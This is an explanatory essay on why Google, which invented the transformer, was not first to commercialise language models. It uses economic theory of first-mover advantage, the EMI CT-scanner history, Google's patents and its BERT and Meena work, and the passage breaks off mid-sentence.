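# Why inventing the transformer did not bring Google the first commercial success: first-mover advantage in AI models

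## The economics of moving first, and what a transformer is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use the transformer, a neural-network design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017. OpenAI, then a research company much smaller than Google, built the first big business on it after releasing the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Since then Google has recovered, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, has passed OpenAI in revenue. (Revenue for companies this young is usually given as a run rate, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year.) Economists had already spent decades studying other industries in which one firm invented a technology, another was first to sell it successfully, and the ranking later changed.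 Their tools explain a good part of what happened here.

Firms play several roles in a new market, and everyday talk about "winning" often confuses them. An inventor makes something new that works. Commercialisation is the separate job of turning it into a product that customers pay for. The first mover, or pioneer, is the first firm to sell in a market, whether or not it made the invention, and any firm that enters later is a follower. Suppliers sell what all these firms need, which for language models is mainly chips and rented computing power. One company can play several of these roles. Google invented the transformer, followed OpenAI into the chatbot market, and rents out computing power to other AI companies.

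Observers often name different first movers because they define the market differently, as the strategy scholar Marvin Lieberman points out in his encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010). OpenAI has a good claim to being first in general-purpose text models, but Google's translation service entered the wider market for language software years earlier.

### Who profits from an innovation

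*Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), by David Teece, a business economist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the standard account of why innovating firms often earn little from their innovations while customers, imitators and other companies in the industry benefit. Teece argues that who profits depends on appropriability, the dominant design and complementary assets.

Appropriability is how well an innovator can keep the profits of an innovation from imitators, whether by law, by secrecy or because the thing is hard to copy. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 article, Teece puts the formula for Coca-Cola syrup at the high end of the scale and the simplex algorithm at the low end. Coca-Cola can sell the drink everywhere and still keep the recipe secret. The simplex algorithm is a mathematical procedure for making the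 best use of limited resources, and anyone who has read it can use it. Patents give limited protection, since rivals can often "invent around" them at modest cost. Knowledge spreads more slowly when it is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and passes mainly through people and practice. A published neural-network design is a few pages of equations, so it is much closer to the simplex algorithm than to the Coca-Cola formula.

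An innovator can still profit when appropriability is weak. In *The Logic of Appropriability* (2006), the economist Sidney Winter shows that an innovator that sells at price P, produces at unit cost c and has a period Δt before rivals arrive earns (P − c)Δt for each unit it sells per period. He notes that this head start alone may cover the cost of innovating. More generally, an inventor has reason to go ahead whenever S × V > C, where V is the total benefit of the invention, S the share the inventor keeps, and C the cost of inventing, so a small S is enough if V is very large. Winter is more doubtful that low appropriability can sustain the later work of bringing an invention to market, which often requires large investments.

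A dominant design is the version of a product that an industry settles on. A new industry usually starts with firms competing over which of several designs is best. Once one design wins, as the Model T did among cars and the DC-3 among airliners, competition shifts to price, scale and accumulated experience. This transition is dangerous for an inventor where imitation is easy, because a follower can alter the basic idea and see the altered version become the standard. Teece advises innovators in that position to let the design "float" and stay close to customers until it is clear what they want.

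Complementary assets are what a firm needs besides the invention to sell it, such as computing power, distribution, brand and customer support. Some are generic, such as a running-shoe factory, which needs little special equipment apart from the moulds for the soles. Others are specialised, meaning that the asset depends on the innovation, the innovation depends on the asset, or both. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, which had no other use. A firm can rent generic assets from many suppliers, but few firms have specialised ones because they take a large investment that is hard to undo.

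Crossing the ease of imitation with the scarcity of the assets gives four outcomes.

| | Complementary assets are common | Complementary assets are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation is hard** | The innovator keeps most of the profit and can simply license the invention | The innovator has time to build or buy the assets, unless someone has locked them up |
| **Imitation is easy** | Rivals enter, prices fall, and most of the gain goes to customers | Most of the profit goes to whoever controls the assets |

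Universal Oil Products, a research firm that developed refining processes, could support itself by licensing because rivals could not easily imitate its technology. Dow Chemical fared worse in the 1960s with rigid polyurethane foam, which many small firms soon copied at lower cost. Cardiac pacemakers were also easy to copy, and the companies with specialised marketing did best. Teece argues that, in the extreme case, a firm with a monopoly of the scarce asset could take all the profit from somebody else's innovation.

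The transformer seems to belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Anyone could read the design, but few firms had the chips, data and distribution to exploit it on a large scale. Google was one of them. In 2017 it had its own data centres, its own AI chips and a search engine that much of the world used every day. On a simple reading of Teece, Google should therefore have won, which makes this case stranger than the familiar one in which bigger companies push aside a small inventor. That reading leaves out the decision to launch. In *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, Teece (2018) concedes that his 1986 article "ducked" the question of why inventions so often fail to reach the market at all, and began its analysis only once a profit was in sight.

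Teece also gives a reason why the inventor of something like the transformer should expect to keep little of its value. In Teece's terms, AI is an enabling technology, one that keeps improving and makes it easier to invent new products in other fields. Pioneers of such technologies typically capture a tiny fraction of their value, because so much of the benefit goes to others who did not pay for the research (knowledge spillovers). *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) bases its analysis of competition in generative AI on the same concepts of appropriability and complementary assets.

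### What a firm gains by going first, and by waiting

First-mover advantage is the extra profit or market share a firm has because it entered first. Causation is hard to establish because, as Lieberman notes, a pioneer may do well thanks to skills that would have helped it just as much had it entered third. Lieberman and the marketing scholar David Montgomery shaped the debate with *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), which traces the advantage to three sources.

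One first-mover advantage is technological leadership. A pioneer gains it by improving and lowering its costs with practice (the learning curve), or by winning a race for a patent. Few technologies have moved faster than language models, and Lieberman cautions that such a lead is hard to hold where technology changes quickly, since rivals get more chances to overtake the pioneer.

A pioneer can also pre-empt rivals by taking scarce resources first, such as the best inputs, locations or place in customers' minds. In AI, these might be chip contracts, experienced researchers and a name that the public uses for the whole category. Lieberman finds the idea appealing in theory but thinks pre-emption seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

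A first mover can also benefit from switching costs, which are the money, time or trouble it takes a customer to change supplier. A business that has adapted its software to one model and trained its staff on it has some reason to stay. These costs are lower for a customer that already uses several competing suppliers, a practice called multi-homing. Lieberman's later entry adds network effects, which arise when customers want a common standard or want to be where other users are.

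Followers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's research and on the money it spent teaching customers what the product is for. To use outside research, though, a firm needs absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and apply that research, which depends on doing research of its own. Followers also face less uncertainty, because a firm that waits until the dominant design is visible avoids paying for the experiments that failed. And they may compete against established firms that are slow to respond because their customers, equipment and habits suit the old product. Those firms also face what economists call the replacement effect, a weaker incentive to launch a product that would replace profits they already earn.

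From this, Lieberman advises large companies and start-ups differently. A large company with marketing and production in place often does better to watch a new market and enter as rapid growth begins. A start-up lacks those assets, so its better chance is to go first. By that standard, OpenAI was right to move early, and Google could defend waiting if it did so deliberately rather than out of inertia.

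Moving first still does not guarantee success. In a later handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery complain that popular writing treats first-mover advantages as "a birthright", when many pioneers disappear. In an interview for UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026), Lieberman said only that "being first is better in some circumstances".

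### How a transformer works

What a transformer is determines how much a follower could take from Google and what it had to supply itself. A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, gives the typical vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. It also adds numbers that mark each token's position, because nothing else in the original design records word order.

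A word's meaning depends on the words around it, which a transformer takes into account through an operation called attention. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement of the design, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The model compares "bank" with every other word and gives "river" a high score, so it mixes much of "river" into its representation of "bank", which then stands for a shore rather than a financial institution.

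The exact definition is in Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. From each token's vector the model computes three more: a query (what context would help to interpret this token), a key (what context this token can offer) and a value (the content it passes on). Multiplying the query of "bank" by the key of "river" gives a score for how much "river" bears on "bank". For all tokens at once the formula is

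Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three of the words, that "river", "crossing" and "arrived" score 3, 1 and 0 against "bank". Their weights come out at 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the new vector for "bank" is the sum of the three value vectors in those proportions. The original transformer made eight such sets of comparisons side by side, passed the result through a simpler neural network, and repeated the whole block six times. Some current models repeat it more than a hundred times.

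Most earlier language systems were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, so each step must wait for the one before it. This makes poor use of the chips that AI companies use, which get their speed from doing many multiplications at once. Given a passage of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent layer needs 1,000 steps in sequence, while an attention layer can make its million comparisons together. Attention also connects distant words directly, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Uszkoreit put the gain in training speed at up to a factor of ten. Because the design can use so many chips at once, it also makes computing power a more valuable complementary asset.

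A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it transforms its input. Training adjusts the weights, over trillions of tokens of text, so that the model's prediction of each next token comes closer to the token that follows. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer. Parallel processing mainly speeds up training, where the whole text is available from the start. During inference, the model still produces one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

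### From two halves to one

The transformer that Vaswani and colleagues tested on translation had two halves. The encoder reads the whole source sentence and can relate each token to those on either side of it. The decoder writes the translation from left to right, using the encoder's output and the tokens it has written so far. A decoder-only model is a transformer with only the part that generates text, trained to predict the next token.

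By January 2018, Google researchers had built an early decoder-only transformer, the variant on which OpenAI would build its business. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) set out to generate Wikipedia articles from long source documents. They dropped the encoder, which cut the number of weights almost in half, joined source and article into one sequence with a separator between them, and trained the decoder to predict each next token. The version with an encoder did best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of source text and failed to learn at 2,000. The decoder-only version kept improving up to 4,000 tokens, where the chips ran out of memory, and a form of attention that used less memory extended it to 11,000.

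This form is so useful commercially because it is general. Once everything sits in one sequence, a question, a contract to summarise and half a computer program are all text to continue, so a single model can serve customers who want quite different things. A company can sell access to it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model for a fee. Winter observes that an innovation in its early stages is a set of options, which a firm might pursue in many ways. In 2017 the transformer was a very good translation system, and a general text generator was one of the things it might become.

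The decoder-only model has since become the dominant design. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, a Google DeepMind study, attribute this mostly to the success of OpenAI's GPT models and not to any failing of the older encoder-decoder design. They trained both kinds on the same data, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion weights. After further training on examples of tasks, the encoder-decoder models did as well or better and were more efficient at inference. Before that extra training, however, the decoder-only models were far better at tasks, and they generally made better use of a given amount of computing power. OpenAI's choice therefore had an advantage for a company that planned to spend heavily on computing, and the industry followed before anyone had thoroughly compared how the two designs scale.

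Some parts of such a model are easier for a follower to copy than others. The basic design is public, but the weights are a computer file that a company can keep on its own servers while selling only the model's answers. Other companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, though Barolo points out that open weights do not mean open data. Even when the weights are secret, a rival with access to the answers can try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The hardest part to copy is the experience of having trained a large model before. Much of that experience is tacit knowledge, and a competitor's surest way to get it is to hire the people who have it.

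## What happened to pioneers in other industries

EMI, a British music and electronics company, is Teece's leading example of an innovator that lost to the owners of complementary assets. It was the first to sell the CT scanner, which uses a computer to combine X-ray readings from many angles into a picture of a slice through the body. EMI's scanner business collapsed in 1979, the same year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

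### EMI and the CT scanner

Mitchell (1991), in *Playing leap-frog with Elephants*, traced the early history of CT scanners using public sources and interviews with people at EMI and its competitors. American academics had built the earliest scanners, but none was on sale. EMI's 1967 research prototype needed nine days to collect the data for an image and two and a half hours to compute it. By 1972 EMI had a commercial head scanner that produced an image in five minutes. The company predicted a world market of about 25 machines, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM: History of CT shows its clinical importance*. American hospitals alone had about 1,000 by the end of 1977.

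The United States became the biggest market for CT scanners because its hospitals could pass the price, about $300,000 for a head scanner, on to insurers. EMI installed its first scanners there in 1973 and had almost no competition until 1975. Mitchell's figures show what happened in the US market after that.

| | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMI | 100% | 98% | 71% | 37% | 41% |
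| Technicare | 0% | 0% | 11% | 46% | 20% |
| General Electric | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 17% |
| All others | 0% | 2% | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Total CT sales ($ million) | 7 | 20 | 80 | 160 | 360 |

Each new generation of scanner after the first came from a competitor. Speed mattered because patients breathe and move, which blurs a slow scan. Technicare, which already made nuclear imaging equipment, took the lead in 1976 with a body scanner that took less than two minutes per scan. EMI answered with a similar machine and a larger American sales force, and regained the lead in 1977. By then General Electric (GE) was selling a scanner with a wide, fan-shaped beam that cut the scan time to about five seconds.

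EMI's engineers could not agree on how to respond. The British wanted to improve the older design and sell it for less, while the Americans thought that US hospitals would pay for speed. John F. Moore gives the American side in *Development of the EMI 7070 and Beyond*. British managers would not tell the Americans the mathematics for reconstructing an image, so one of the Americans worked it out from the British software. The Americans' scanner, the 7070, could rotate in three seconds, and EMI booked more than 80 orders within a year. But it was nine months late, after a dispute in which British managers backed a rival design and pressed for the 7070 to be cancelled. Meanwhile, GE brought out a better model and offered heavy discounts. Moore's account comes through a company that some of the American engineers founded, so it may be unfair to the British, though Mitchell describes the same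 split. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* adds that EMI was busy buying businesses unrelated to medicine, including Blackpool Tower, and that its medical business had no full-time head for some time.

EMI's rivals also had complementary assets that it lacked. Scanners were so complicated that hospitals needed training and quick repairs, and manufacturers learned what to improve through their own sales and service staff. At the end of 1974 EMI had five people doing this work in the United States. Customers were soon waiting more than a year for delivery, and EMI's American factory did not open until late 1976. GE had the country's largest direct sales network for X-ray equipment, and some hospitals bought most of their equipment from it. Technicare already knew how to process medical images by computer. Teece credits both companies with a reputation for quality, reliability and service, and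 thinks EMI should have found a partner such as the German manufacturer Siemens.

EMI did use partners elsewhere, but this risked creating competitors. In Japan, it relied on Toshiba to sell its scanners and licensed Toshiba to make them. By early 1978, Toshiba was developing its own scanner from the licensed design. The drug company Searle left the CT market that year, even though it was a leader in nuclear imaging and had a fan-beam scanner. GE, by contrast, had a fast design, long relationships with hospitals and the money to keep improving.

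Demand then fell. *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1981), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), counts about 480 new American installations in 1977 and 270 in 1978. Manufacturers blamed new rules that made hospitals seek approval for expensive equipment. OTA thought the manufacturers had also overestimated how many scanners they could sell. EMI's medical electronics division made $29.1 million in the 1977 financial year, then lost $28.7 million in 1978 and $27.8 million in 1979.

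Thorn Electrical Industries bought EMI in December 1979 and tried to sell the scanner business to GE. Teece writes that GE acquired it. According to OTA, however, GE got only the operations outside the United States, because the Justice Department thought a full takeover would probably break antitrust law. Teece writes that EMI lost the lead within six years of entering the United States and had left the business by the eighth year.

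EMI's early sales did little to protect it from competitors. In May 1980, its machines still made up 37.5% of the scanners in use in the United States, more than any rival's. Yet OTA puts EMI's worldwide scanner sales in 1979 at an estimated $15 million, compared with $100 million for GE. Switching costs seem to have been low, since a hospital with an EMI scanner could buy its next one from another company.

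In the chatbot market, OpenAI was somewhat like EMI, a first mover facing a larger company that already had the customers. Google looks more like GE, except that Google had invented the underlying technology.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

Google's case alone cannot show how often pioneers lose. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum and tyres to video recorders. They used 450 articles and 125 books, looking for accounts that neutral observers wrote while each market was new. From these they worked out which firm sold first, which led during the market's early growth, and which led at the time of the study. The old sources mattered because people tend to remember the winners. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the world's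 biggest chain of highway restaurants, a description that many readers would now guess referred to McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer in 36 of the categories they studied. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed, meaning that they had stopped selling in the category under their original brand. Pioneers' average market share was 10%, with failures counted as zero, and only 11% of pioneers still led their markets. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer had led for five years. The failure rate was 67% for pioneers of durable goods and 28% for pioneers of goods that people use up and buy again, a difference that Golder and Tellis attributed to faster technological change in durable goods. The sample probably made pioneers look more successful than they were, because Golder and Tellis took some categories from a list of markets with long-lasting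 leaders and chose others because the pioneer was famous.

The firms that led during a market's early growth did much better. Only 8% of these early leaders failed, their average market share was 28%, and 53% still led their markets when Golder and Tellis did their study. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five in post-war categories. The firms that led at the time of the study had entered even later, an average of 20 years after the pioneer, or 11 in post-war categories. Golder and Tellis think early leaders succeeded because they saw an opportunity and committed large resources to it. However, the comparison is biased towards followers, because a firm had to be successful already to count as an early leader, while pioneers were counted whether or not they succeeded.

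Earlier research had found pioneers to be much more successful. Much of it used PIMS, a database of information that companies supplied about their own businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail* gives the average market shares in those studies as about 30% for pioneers, 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants. But the database covered only surviving businesses, and a single employee at each reported when it had entered the market. Businesses could also call themselves "one of the pioneers", and 52% did, including several competitors in the same market. Staff at a successful firm may assume that it came first. One study that used another database identified Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

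If 47% of pioneers have a market share of zero and the average for all pioneers is 10%, the surviving 53% must average 10 ÷ 0.53, or about 19%. Leaving out failed firms therefore accounts for nine of the 20 percentage points between Golder and Tellis's result and the older figure of 30%. Golder and Tellis think the rest probably comes from how the older studies identified pioneers.

### Whether followers fail more often

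A failure rate of 47% is hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary followers fail. Robinson and Min (2002) compared pioneers with early followers in 167 new markets for industrial goods, each with a single identifiable pioneer. They used the *Thomas Register*, a buying guide that lists American manufacturers by product. They found that 66% of the pioneers survived at least ten years, compared with 48% of the 267 early followers, which typically entered about three years later.

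Much of that gap came from the period when the pioneer had no competitors. When Robinson and Min started counting only from the arrival of the first follower, the gap at ten years shrank from 18 percentage points to seven, small enough to be due to chance. They also included only markets that lasted at least ten years, so they missed pioneers whose entire market failed early.

This result conflicts less with Golder and Tellis's than it seems to, because a pioneer can outlive its first followers and still lose to a much later one. Robinson and Min covered the first decade of industrial markets, while Golder and Tellis followed mostly consumer brands for decades, some for more than a century.

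Min's doctoral dissertation, *Order of market entry and survival risk*, separates markets by how new the product was. In markets for incremental innovations, pioneers survived significantly more often than early followers. But 55 pioneers of "really new" products did no better than the 101 early followers in their markets. A general-purpose chatbot was surely closer to a really new product than to an incremental one, so OpenAI could not count on the survival advantage that pioneers had in the full sample.

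Survival and market share are also imperfect measures of success, because a firm can have both and earn little. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for about 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Customers still favoured the pioneers, but higher costs outweighed the benefit. Lieberman and Montgomery add that survival may not be the aim, since many technology start-ups hope a larger company will buy them.

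### When the technology keeps improving

A pioneer's prospects also depend on how much the technology improves after the pioneer enters the market. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra, 2002) presents a mathematical model with two opposing effects. Where customers have different tastes, the pioneer can take the most attractive position and leave the others to its rivals. But a later entrant can use newer technology, which may let it make a better product at a lower cost (the "vintage effect").

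A test of the model on 36 product categories found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where the vintage effect was large. In the 12 categories with data on what consumers valued, pioneers did better where buyers cared more about variety and worse where they cared more about quality.

Mobile phone networks followed a similar pattern. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2016 study of European operators by Jaime Gomez and colleagues, which found that the pioneers of second-generation (2G) networks lost their advantages in both market share and profit when 3G arrived. A leader can survive such changes if it pays for the next generation in time. Lieberman and Montgomery recount that Samsung did this in memory chips, earning high profits at the start of each generation and reinvesting them in the next.

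On this evidence, language models look like a hard market for a pioneer, because most customers want the most capable model they can afford for difficult work. An early entrant would have to stay close to the best technology in each generation, as Samsung did, or find customers who value something other than capability.

### Who was first in copiers

All these counts depend on who is named as the pioneer. For the office copier, Golder and Tellis name 3M, whose Thermofax machine appeared in 1950, nine years before Xerox entered. They therefore count Xerox as a follower that won, though many people would call it the pioneer. They quote a 1959 *Business Week* article reporting that most of the roughly 30 makers of copying machines were already in the office market that Xerox was about to join.

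Lieberman and Montgomery reject this classification. They argue that Xerox pioneered a different market, the one for plain-paper copiers. If so, Xerox is evidence for first-mover advantage.

Golder and Tellis defined markets broadly, grouping products that buyers treated as close substitutes. They did so because researchers who can define markets as narrowly as they like can call the leader of every small category its pioneer, and then no evidence could count against first-mover advantage. They also included some narrower categories, such as light beer and diet cola, and pioneers did no better in those. Grouping substitutes is sensible, but it does not settle the argument about Xerox. An office could copy a letter on either kind of machine, so the two were substitutes at first. But if plain-paper copies were so much better that buyers soon stopped considering anything else, Lieberman and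 Montgomery have a point. Golder and Tellis themselves allow that a big enough improvement in technology may create a new category.

Robinson and Min's markets may be too narrow. The *Thomas Register* lists 128 types of lights, among them aircraft lights and aisle lights, so a long-established lighting company could count as the pioneer of a small new category and might well survive for reasons unrelated to being first. Robinson and Min defend the narrow categories because industrial buyers shop for a particular kind of light. That is reasonable for studying suppliers of aisle lights, but it makes their result a weaker guide to what happens when a company starts a new industry.

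### What it costs to copy

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) made the classic measurements of how quickly and cheaply rivals can copy an innovation. Lieberman and Montgomery report their findings that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and had duplicated 60% of the patented innovations within four years. Mansfield later found that detailed information about a new product or process tended to leak out within about a year.

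A follower therefore saved only about a third of the cost. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed firms about how they protect innovations and what copying would cost. The economist F. M. Scherer cites their finding that, in 86% of industries, duplicating a major unpatented new product would cost more than half of what the first mover spent on research and development. Scherer notes that for something like a new airliner, an imitator may have to spend as much as the first mover and take just as long.

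The survey by Levin and colleagues also found that firms in many industries valued lead time, meaning a head start over rivals, and the cost savings that come with experience more than patents. Patents mattered most in relatively few industries, notably pharmaceuticals. Managers in semiconductors and computers rated them far behind lead time. Mansfield and colleagues estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation in electronics by only about 7%. Secrecy works better for a manufacturing process than for a product, since a rival can buy the product and take it apart. In later surveys, American manufacturers in most industries rated secrecy and lead time above patents.

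EMI's patents gave it little protection. Mitchell reports that most competitors ignored them, hoping that courts would throw them out or that EMI would settle. EMI sued Technicare, Pfizer and GE. Johnson & Johnson, which had taken over Technicare's scanner business, agreed to pay $15 million to settle, about half of what EMI's medical division lost in 1978 alone.

Pioneers' lead time has also shortened. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major product innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. An inventor that delays selling can therefore lose its head start before earning anything.

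## Google, 2017 to 2022: publishing the transformer and holding back a chatbot

Google published the transformer in June 2017 and still had no chatbot open to the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In between, it patented the design, used it to improve Search, and built two chatbots that could talk about almost any subject.

### What the 2017 paper tested

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks, training it on 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's wording matches a human translator's on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the earlier systems they compared it with were ensembles, which combine the output of several models.

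| | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.0 | 40.6 |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 |
| Base transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 |
| Big transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 |

The German result was a clear record, but the French one is less certain because Vaswani and colleagues give 41.8 in their abstract and 41.0 in their discussion of the results. The lower figure still beats every earlier single model, but not the best ensemble.

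Many university laboratories could have afforded to train the transformer, and Google released the code. The base model took 12 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia chips, and the big model took three and a half days, or 672 chip-hours. The researchers estimated that the big English-to-German model needed about 30% of the computation used for the best earlier ensemble.

Two smaller results suggested that the transformer had potential beyond translation. The researchers trained one to parse English sentences, or work out their grammatical structure. With almost no tuning for the task, it beat nearly all the specialised parsers. They also varied the size of the translation model and found that bigger versions generally did better. They planned to extend the transformer to images, audio and video, but did not mention conversation.

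### Why Google published it

Publishing was normal for a research group like Google's. Technology companies usually share new techniques to get feedback, attract talent and build a community of supporters, according to a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives carried in July 2023. Google also expected to gain from almost any advance in AI, because so many of its products could use one. In Winter's terms, a small share of a very large benefit would have been enough.

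Keeping the transformer secret might not have given Google much of a lead anyway. In May 2017, Facebook researchers published a fast translation system with a different design that also suited parallel chips, and an ensemble of these models had set the scores that the transformer had to beat. Secrecy could also have led researchers who wanted to publish to leave for a company that let them.

Google's senior managers did not treat the transformer as a special case. Several of its inventors have said their bosses seldom asked about the project. Google became more protective of its research after others had profited from it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes a reported plan to stop rivals such as OpenAI from exploiting Google's most valuable new research.

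### What the patents cover

Google filed its first provisional patent application for the transformer on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before the paper came out. A patent's claims are numbered definitions of what nobody else may make, use or sell without permission. A product generally infringes a claim only if it contains every element of that claim, so each extra element makes the claim easier to avoid.

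Google's later patent filings cast doubt on the view that its patents never covered OpenAI's GPT models. Some people hold that view because the first transformer patent, US 10,452,978, which dates from October 2019, claims a system with both an encoder and a decoder, and GPT models have no encoder.

| Google filing | What the main claim requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patent 10,452,978 | An encoder and a decoder, with attention | Grant in October 2019 |
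| Patent 10,719,764 | A decoder that applies attention to the output so far | Grant in July 2020 |
| Application 16/988,547 | A network that applies attention to preceding positions | Filing in August 2020 |
| Decoder-only patents | One sequence of input and output so far, from which the network picks the next token | First filing in October 2017, grants from January 2023 |

The second patent is a continuation of the first, so it uses the same description but makes different claims. *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) claims a decoder that computes a query, keys and values from the earlier output positions. The main claim does not include an encoder, and the link between encoder and decoder appears only in claim 7, as an optional refinement. The decoder must still receive some representation of the input, so a court might have to decide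 whether a chatbot user's prompt qualifies.

The August 2020 application has the same title but a broader main claim. Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2020) drop the words "encoder" and "decoder" from that claim and describe a network that applies attention to the positions before the current one. This is a fair description of almost any modern language model.

Google had also filed for a patent on the decoder-only design itself in October 2017, three months before the Wikipedia paper appeared. The inventors are the seven people who wrote that paper. The main claim in Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks*, sets out a loop:

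1. Join the input to whatever output the system has produced so far.
2. Pass this combined sequence through layers of attention, masked so that no position can draw on later ones.
3. Produce a score for every possible next token.
4. Select one, add it to the output and start again.

ChatGPT writes its answers in much the same way. But these are the claims as Google filed them, and patent examiners often make applicants narrow their claims before granting a patent. Trea's *Ryan Sepassi*, a list of one inventor's patents, dates the first decoder-only grant to 17 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, and a second to January 2024. Patent Leaderboard's *Ryan Sepassi* includes a third, from July 2025.

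Google does not appear to have sued anyone over these patents. It seems to have wanted them mainly for defence, so that it could countersue a company that sued it first. OpenAI similarly pledged in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use its own patents only defensively, unless someone threatens or harms it or its users. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas technology company has sued Anthropic over attention patents.

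A lawsuit would also have been risky. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including pure mathematics, and a defendant would have argued that attention is an abstract idea. A court that agreed could have invalidated Google's patents. Suing a much smaller competitor would have looked bad too, because the US Justice Department had been suing Google since 2020 for monopolising search.

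The transformer was therefore easy to imitate partly because Google published the method, released the code and left its patents unused. A more aggressive owner might have slowed its rivals or charged them for licences, although the surveys of computer makers and other manufacturers suggest that patents would have protected it less than a head start would.

### An early system that wrote articles

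Google's decoder-only model of January 2018 was closer to a product than one might expect from its place in the history of neural networks. Liu and colleagues trained it on almost 1.9 million Wikipedia articles. For each article, they gathered the text of its cited sources and of pages from the top ten Google results for its section titles. They removed Wikipedia pages and copies of them, ranked the remaining paragraphs by relevance to the article's title, and gave the highest-ranked ones to the model, which wrote the article's opening section.

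They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the wording matches the real article. An encoder-decoder transformer given the same short input length scored 22.6 when the source text came only from citations and 34.2 when the researchers added search results. An older recurrent network scored 12.7. The plain decoder-only model scored 33.6, slightly below the encoder-decoder, even though it was better at predicting the next token. The best decoder-only version, which used less memory and had extra specialised layers, scored 38.8.

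By early 2018, Google had a prototype that could write fluent summaries of web pages on a topic. AI search products now do something similar on a much larger scale. Google clearly knew that a transformer could write answers, not just translate sentences, although the prototype could not hold a conversation and a score of 38.8 does not show that its statements were true.

### BERT in Search

The transformer Google used in Search was BERT, which its researchers introduced in October 2018. BERT keeps only the transformer's encoder. Google trained it by hiding about 15% of the tokens in a passage and having it predict them from the words on both sides. This training makes a model good at interpreting text but poor at generating it, and Google did not use BERT to generate text in Search. BERT set records on 11 language tasks, and Google released both the code and the trained models for free.

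A year later Google began using BERT to understand search queries. In Google's example, a user asked whether a Brazilian traveller to the United States needs a visa. The older system had overlooked the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. In October 2019 Google expected BERT to help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States, and called the change its biggest improvement to Search in five years. By October 2020 it was using BERT for almost every query in English.

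Google did use its invention. Translation and Search were already huge, so even a small improvement reached a great many people without a new brand or sales force. BERT also suited the existing business because people still saw a page of links with advertisements around them. A program that answered questions directly would have changed that page.

### Meena and LaMDA

In January 2020, Google announced such a program, a chatbot called Meena with 2.6 billion weights, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Its makers, among them the engineer Daniel De Freitas, asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. ("I don't know" usually makes sense but isn't specific, because it could answer almost any question.) Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for Mitsuku, an award-winning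 chatbot built on hand-written rules.

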